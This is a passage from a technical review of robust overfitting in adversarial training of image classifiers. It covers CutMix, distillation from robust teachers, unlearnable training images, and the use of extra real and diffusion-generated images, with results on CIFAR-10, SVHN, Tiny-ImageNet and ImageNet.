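| Dataset, norm and network | Baseline robust error | CutMix robust error | Baseline clean error | CutMix clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ResNet-18 | 49.5 | 47.7 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 28-layer Wide ResNet | 45.6 | 42.5 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 70-layer Wide ResNet | 42.9 | 39.9 | 14.7 | 12.8 |
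| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 28-layer Wide ResNet | 27.4 | 23.9 | 11.4 | 8.7 |
| SVHN, 28-layer Wide ResNet | 43.2 | 42.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 28-layer Wide ResNet | 78.2 | 76.2 | 46.7 | 46.3 |

Among these networks, clean error rose only for the ResNet-18, probably because CutMix makes the training task too hard for a small network. CutMix helped little on SVHN, as Rebuffi and colleagues had expected, because SVHN photographs often contain several digits and a pasted patch can add one that conflicts with the label.

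These results narrow the 2020 conclusion without overturning it. Rice and colleagues claimed that no approach "in isolation" improved significantly on early stopping, and CutMix alone did not. They also found that adding cutout or mixup to early stopping helped little, which is still true without weight averaging. But these results contradict the broader impression that early stopping sets the limit on how robust a network can become from the same training images, a limit AWP had already exceeded in 2020.

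A remedy that stops robust error from rising as training continues can be useful even if it doesn't lower the best error. Mixup failed by the 2020 standard, but its flat error curve became useful once there was a way to combine the checkpoints along it.

### When a robust teacher fails

In adversarial distillation, a student network learns to match a robust teacher's predictions while under attack. Lee and Chung found a negative correlation between the teacher's robustness and the student's across a collection of published robust networks. Some very robust teachers led to students with severe robust overfitting.

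They traced the problem to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly, which they called the robustly unlearnable set. This set consists of the images that all 60 networks in their comparison got wrong. It contained 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for a ResNet-18, 8,979 for the smaller MobileNetV2, and 1,559 for a 34-layer Wide ResNet. Since larger networks could classify many of the images, most of them are probably not simply mislabelled.

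A large teacher may classify such an image confidently by using a feature that the student cannot represent. The student can then match the teacher only by memorising details peculiar to that image. With two classes, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score is

student's probability − teacher's probability

for the correct class. If the student is undecided, at 0.5, and the teacher gives 0.99, the gradient is −0.49, almost the same as with an ordinary label. If the teacher is also undecided, the gradient is zero, so the student has no reason to memorise anything.

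Lee and Chung tested this by building CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable ones. As the share grew, ResNet-18s trained with ordinary adversarial training or with a confident teacher became less accurate on attacked test images. Students of an uncertain teacher stayed robust even at 20%. Their robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, which suggests that they did not fit the unlearnable images.

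They measured a teacher's uncertainty by the entropy of its class probabilities p, −Σ p ln p. Entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1, and 2.30 when ten classes have equal probabilities. The table compares two teachers, with results averaged over five distillation methods. Errors are in per cent, and the gap and the rise are in percentage points.

| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Clean error, final | PGD-20 error, final | AutoAttack error, final | Robust gap, final | Rise |
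|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 15.7 | 57.5 | 59.3 | 53.2 | 7.23 |
| 1.882 | 14.9 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 28.1 | 0.53 |

The uncertain teacher lowered both the students' error at the best checkpoint and the rise in error afterwards. If Lee and Chung measured the rise with the same 20-step PGD attack, the best errors were about 50.3% with the confident teacher and 44.5% with the uncertain one, so 5.8 points of the final 12.5-point difference were present at the best checkpoints and the other 6.7 came from the later rise. The choice of distillation method mattered much less than the choice of teacher. Across all methods, error rose by 5.1 to 8.0 points with the confident teacher and by 0.3 to 0.7 with the uncertain one.

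The comparison of two teachers cannot show that uncertainty specifically on the unlearnable images affects student robustness. The confident teacher was a 70-layer network trained with generated images, and the uncertain one had 34 layers. A teacher with an average entropy of 1.88 on these images may also give softer predictions on the rest, and soft labels are known to reduce robust overfitting. However, Lee and Chung found that entropy on the unlearnable images predicted student robustness across many more teachers. Researchers could isolate the cause by softening one confident teacher's predictions only on the unlearnable images, then only on an equal number of learnable ones.

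Choosing a teacher in practice does not require the full set of 60 networks. Lee and Chung took the images that a single PGD-trained network got wrong at its best epoch and calculated each candidate teacher's entropy on them under a ten-step attack.

### The theory behind the unlearnable set

Lee and Chung also proved a version of their explanation in a patch model similar to Li and Li's. Learnable examples contain a signal u, and unlearnable examples contain a different signal v, with random noise in the other patches. The student's weights stay perpendicular to v throughout training, so it cannot detect v.

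With only learnable examples, adversarial training learns u, never memorises the noise, and reaches a robust test error close to zero. With a few unlearnable examples, the student still learns u first, but then reduces the remaining loss by memorising the noise in those examples. An attacker can exploit the memorised noise on new images, so robust error is at least about 50%, even on test examples that contain u. A confident teacher leads to the same result, whereas an uncertain teacher prevents it for longer than memorisation would otherwise take.

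This is closer to robust overfitting than Li and Li's theorem. The attack leaves part of the useful signal intact, and the student learns that signal before it memorises noise, so robust test error could plausibly fall and then rise. But the theorems describe only the error at the end of training. As in Li and Li's model, the training attack cannot perturb the noise patches.

The theorem also covers far fewer unlearnable examples than the experiments found. In the theorem, their number can grow only in proportion to log d, where d is the number of entries per patch. For N training examples, d must be at least of order N². If N = 50,000 and d = N², log d is about 22, whereas the experiments found more than 5,000 unlearnable images for a ResNet-18.

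A harder problem is that larger networks have far fewer unlearnable images but do not overfit less. In Chengyu Dong and colleagues' runs, robust error rose slightly more for a 34-layer Wide ResNet than for a ResNet-18, although the Wide ResNet's unlearnable set is less than a third as large. The larger network may memorise each of these images more thoroughly, or a few of them may be enough to cause the rise, as in the theorem. Training each network on the full training set without its own unlearnable images, and comparing it with a control run that leaves out the same number of random images, would show how much of the rise depends on the unlearnable ones.

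## More data, real and generated

Penalties, weight averaging and distillation all use the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Adding new images can lower robust error further. In Rice and colleagues' 2020 experiments, extra data was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping. By April 2026, the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench all used images from a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training data.

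### Why extra images differ from a penalty

A penalty on the weights discourages every kind of fitting, including learning what all dogs have in common as well as what is peculiar to one photograph.

Adding training images reduces the benefit of memorising individual images without reducing the benefit of learning patterns they share. A pattern that helps with every dog lowers the average training loss by the same amount however many dogs there are. Memorising one image lowers the loss only on that image, which contributes less to the average as the training set grows.

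Rice and colleagues' standard run makes about 78,000 updates with 128 images each, so the network processes about 10 million images, counting repeats. Over that many updates, each image appears 200 times if the training set has 50,000 images, but only ten times if it has 1 million. If memorising an image lowers its own loss by 1, the average loss falls by 1/50,000 with the smaller set and by 1/1,000,000 with the larger one.

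Researchers usually mix the two sources in every batch. If 30% of each batch comes from the original 50,000 images and 70% from 1 million new ones, each original image appears 60 times over the same 78,000 updates, and each new one appears seven times. The original images still repeat often, but they account for less than a third of each update.

### Half a million images without labels

Schmidt and colleagues' theorem suggested that robust classification might need far more data than ordinary classification. Labelling images by hand is expensive, so Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used unlabelled ones. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

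1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images. These predicted labels are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

For CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web.

The pseudo-labels do not have to be perfect. When Carmon and colleagues kept just 8,000 of CIFAR-10's true labels and treated the other images as unlabelled, the final network was about as robust as the best fully supervised network of the time. With 2,000 labels, its robust accuracy was only two percentage points lower. They had used a selection model to choose the 500,000 extra images, so most were relevant to the task. A random collection of images from the web might help less.

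Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the same data. Half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the pseudo-labelled images, so an epoch took twice as much computation as usual. The best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training, but the error averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs.

They attributed this 6.9-point difference mainly to fluctuation. The robust test error varied by almost ten points between epochs, even after the training error had levelled off, while the smoothed curve stayed fairly flat. The standard deviation over the last five epochs was 4.3 points. If a flat curve fluctuated at random with that standard deviation, the lowest of 200 values would be about 12 points below the average, so the difference is no evidence of a steady rise.

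The clean errors also support their reading. Clean error rose from 17.2% at the best checkpoint to an average of 23.0% at the end, accounting for 5.8 points of the 6.9-point increase in robust error. The share of images that the network misclassified only under attack grew by 1.1 points, compared with 8.7 in the main CIFAR-10 run. The classifier as a whole was unstable, whereas robust overfitting usually leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged.

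Early stopping was still necessary, but now because test accuracy varied between checkpoints. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is only about half a point, so most of this variation reflects real differences between checkpoints, and choosing a good one gives a better network.

This run also shows that repetition alone does not cause robust overfitting. Over 200 epochs, each CIFAR-10 image would still appear 200 times, as in ordinary training, but every update would also use the new images.

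### Images from a generator

80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, looked for a substitute that needed no outside images. They trained a generative model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, used an ordinary classifier to label its output, and trained a robust network to minimise

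α · (attacked loss on real images) + (1 − α) · (attacked loss on generated images)

where both losses are averages and α sets the influence of the real images.

Images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 contain no information beyond what comes from that dataset and the generator's design, so it is not obvious why they should help. Gowal and colleagues argued that extra images need to be diverse and complement the training set. Cropping or blending produces images close to the originals, whereas a generator can fill in the space between them.

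They tested this with a crude generator. For each class, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixel values of its 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples. The resulting million images were extremely blurry, but adding them still lowered the robust error of a 28-layer Wide ResNet by 0.93 points when real images made up 80% of each batch. Robust error fell with any share of real images between 50% and 90%, and rose with smaller shares.

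They then compared four modern generators and found that a diffusion model's images matched the real ones most closely. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. The table shows the results of using these images to train a 70-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Errors are in per cent, measured under AutoAttack combined with another strong attack, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

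| Additional training images | Robust error |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9 |
| Real images from 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.1 |
| 100 million generated images | 33.9 |

The generated images therefore worked about as well as the extra real ones, although the networks also differed in how long they trained. The run with generated images lasted 2,000 epochs. If an epoch meant 50,000 images, the network processed 100 million images and trained on each generated image less than once on average.

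Gowal and colleagues also proved conditions under which generated data is sufficient in principle. For a network of limited size, the labelling classifier must be right about every realistic image, and the generator must reproduce the true distribution of images. With unlimited network size and computation, the generator only needs a nonzero chance of producing each realistic image, provided that it never produces an adversarial example for the labelling classifier.

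This explains how blurry samples could help in theory, but it gives little indication of how many are needed. A poor generator might have to produce an enormous number of samples before one came close to a particular photograph with 3,072 pixel values.

### Better images and longer runs

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* replaced this diffusion model with a newer one, the elucidating diffusion model (EDM). EDM's images look no different to a person from the older model's, but their FID is 1.97, compared with 3.17 for the older model. FID is a standard measure of the statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

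A 28-layer Wide ResNet trained with 1 million images from the older generator, a batch size of 1,024 and 800 epochs had an error of 39.3% under AutoAttack. With images from EDM and the same three settings, the error was 36.0%.

Besides image quality, the labels and the selection of images also changed. EDM generates an image for a requested class, so its labels don't depend on a separate classifier. For the sets of 1 million images, Zekai Wang and colleagues generated 5 million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Their result shows the benefit of the whole procedure, and better labels may account for part of that benefit.

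The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results. Real images made up 30% of each batch in the runs with 1 million generated images and 20% in the others. Every epoch had 50,000 images in total, so one can calculate how often each image appeared. Errors are percentages, measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Appearances per real image | Appearances per generated image | Robust error | Clean error |
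|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, width 10 | 1 million | 400 | 120 | 14 | 36.65 | 8.9 |
| | 1 million | 800 | 240 | 28 | 36.04 | 8.6 |
| | 50 million | 1,600 | 320 | 1.3 | 32.83 | 7.7 |
| | 20 million | 2,400 | 480 | 4.8 | 32.69 | 7.6 |
| 70 layers, width 16 | 1 million | 400 | 120 | 14 | 34.46 | 8.0 |
| | 5 million | 800 | 160 | 6.4 | 32.08 | 7.4 |
| | 50 million | 2,000 | 400 | 1.6 | 29.31 | 6.8 |

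Zekai Wang and colleagues reported that EDM's images eliminated robust overfitting. Without generated images, the networks reached their best checkpoint before epoch 90 of 400. In the last row of the table, each real image appears 400 times, as often as in those shorter runs. If the result also holds for this longest run of the larger network, robust overfitting depends on how much the repeated images influence each update, not just on how often they appear.

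They also reported a smaller difference between clean and robust accuracy, which is distinct from both robust overfitting and the robust generalisation gap. For the 70-layer network, the difference was 22.6 points with 50 million generated images, compared with 28.2 points for Gowal and colleagues' earlier network, trained without generated images.

### How far longer training helps

None of these runs shows longer training reducing robustness, but the gains shrink. With 1 million generated images, doubling the number of epochs and the batch size lowered the smaller network's error by only 0.6 points. Going from 1,600 epochs with 50 million images to 2,400 epochs with 20 million lowered it by 0.14 points. When Zekai Wang and colleagues repeated one run five times, the results had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the 0.14-point difference could easily be chance.

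The smaller network may have been close to its limit by then, but the larger one still gained 2.8 points between its last two runs. In most of the table's comparisons, two or three settings change together. A proper test of the effect of longer training would change only the number of epochs and keep the images and batch size fixed.

These runs also involve fewer weight updates than their epoch counts suggest. With a batch size of 2,048, 2,400 epochs contain about 59,000 updates, fewer than the 78,000 in Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch run. They still process many more images, which accounts for most of the compute they need.

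### Other datasets and what the generator knows

Generated images also helped on CIFAR-100, where the 70-layer network's error under AutoAttack was 57.3%, compared with 70.0% for an earlier network of the same design trained without them. On SVHN, where CutMix had helped little, 50 million generated images and longer training lowered the 28-layer network's error from 43.2% to 36.0%.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the benefit of generated images depended heavily on the generator's own training data. The 28-layer network had an error of 78.4% without generated images and 76.6% with 1 million images from an EDM trained only on Tiny-ImageNet. With images from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, from which Tiny-ImageNet is drawn, the error fell to 68.7%. The first EDM used no real images from outside the classifier's training set and lowered the error by less than two points, so most of the larger gain with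 the second EDM came indirectly from the additional real images.

Diffusion models may also be useful for more than generating training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes training a classifier to align its internal features with those of a diffusion model. This improved adversarial training consistently across several datasets and settings, which suggests that sampled images capture only part of what the diffusion model has learned.

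### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard

On 2 April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench for ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 had a robust error of 26.3% and a clean error of 6.3%. It is a 94-layer Wide ResNet from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained it with 300 million synthetic images. The best listed network trained without extra real or generated images had a robust error of 41.9%.

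A second network from Bartoldson and colleagues gives a better idea of the effect of more images. It has 82 layers, a width factor of 8, and less than a third as many weights as Zekai Wang and colleagues' 70-layer network, which was trained with 50 million generated images. Yet its error was 28.4%, compared with 29.3% for the larger network. Better use of data and computation can evidently make up for having far fewer weights, although the number of images was probably not the only change.

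Small networks also benefit from generated data. A ResNet-18 that Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million generated images had an error of 41.5%. Ordinary PGD training gives a ResNet-18 an error of about 52% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint, and ReBAT and the weight-perturbing version of MLCAT lower this to about 49%. Generated data therefore helped this network considerably more than the remedies that use only the original images. Another ResNet-18 on the leaderboard reached 43.3% with 1 million generated images, so most of the improvement doesn't require an enormous set.

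The leaderboard also shows that AutoAttack results are provisional. A method called MeanSparse lowered the AutoAttack error of Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network to 24.7% by adding an operation to it. An attack designed to handle that operation raised the error to 26.9%, slightly above the original network's.

The leaderboard does not show whether these networks still needed early stopping. Zekai Wang and colleagues' claim that robust overfitting disappeared is the most direct evidence that generated data can make early stopping unnecessary. Others could easily confirm this by publishing the final checkpoint's error next to the best checkpoint's.

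### ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so it can test whether more real data helps. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein reported that training for 250 to 300 epochs continued to scale without overfitting. In Rice and colleagues' ImageNet runs, by contrast, robust error rose by more than 20 points. Singh and colleagues used newer networks and a different training procedure.

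Each image appears 300 times in a 300-epoch run, more often than in Rice and colleagues' standard 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, which did overfit. Here too, repetition alone predicts robust overfitting poorly. The number of different images the network would have to memorise and how much each contributes to the loss probably matter more.

Croce and colleagues published an ImageNet table with their code, last updated in March 2025. The most robust network in it, a large transformer called Swin-L, had an error of 40.3% at a radius of 4/255. Another Swin-L had an error of 40.4%, so their ranking means little.

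*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a much larger experiment, not included in that table, in which a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images had an error of 29.0% under AutoAttack. This is a large improvement over the Swin-L networks, but model size and data grew together, so we cannot tell from this result how much each contributed.

### Computation and labels

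A run of 2,000 epochs processes 100 million images, ten times as many as Rice and colleagues' standard run, and the 70-layer network has about seven times as many weights as their 28-layer one. Together, these differences mean training takes roughly 70 times as much compute. Generating 50 million images with about 20 sampling steps each adds about a billion passes through the diffusion model.

In Zekai Wang and colleagues' results for the 70-layer network, robust error fell by slightly more than two points each time the number of processed images doubled, while the set of generated images also grew. At two points per doubling, reducing robust error from 26% to 10% would take eight more doublings, or about 250 times as much training. This rough estimate is probably too low, since the smaller network's gains were already shrinking.

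Wrong labels also limit the benefit of generated data. The ordinary classifier on RobustBench misclassifies 5.2% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. If it made mistakes at the same rate on 1 million generated images, about 52,000 would have the wrong pseudo-label, more than the original training set contains. These mistakes do less damage when each image appears only a few times, because the network is less likely to memorise any one of them. Systematic mistakes are more serious. If the classifier regularly labels a certain kind of dog as a cat, adding more generated images will reinforce that mistake.

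The same applies to labels that an attack makes wrong. In the earlier example of ambiguous cat images, more data would reduce the effect of chance and bring the share of cat labels in the training data closer to 90%, but the correct share for the attacked images would still be 60%.

In extreme cases, an attacked image may no longer show its original class. Gowal and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that no realistic image lies within the attack radius of a realistic image from another class. If the assumption fails at a radius of 8/255, some errors on the leaderboard are unavoidable. When an altered cat looks like a dog, a network that answers "dog" is marked wrong, and one that still answers "cat" will misclassify real dogs that look the same. Human judgements can help identify such images, and Bartoldson and colleagues included a human evaluation in their study of the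 limits of robustness.
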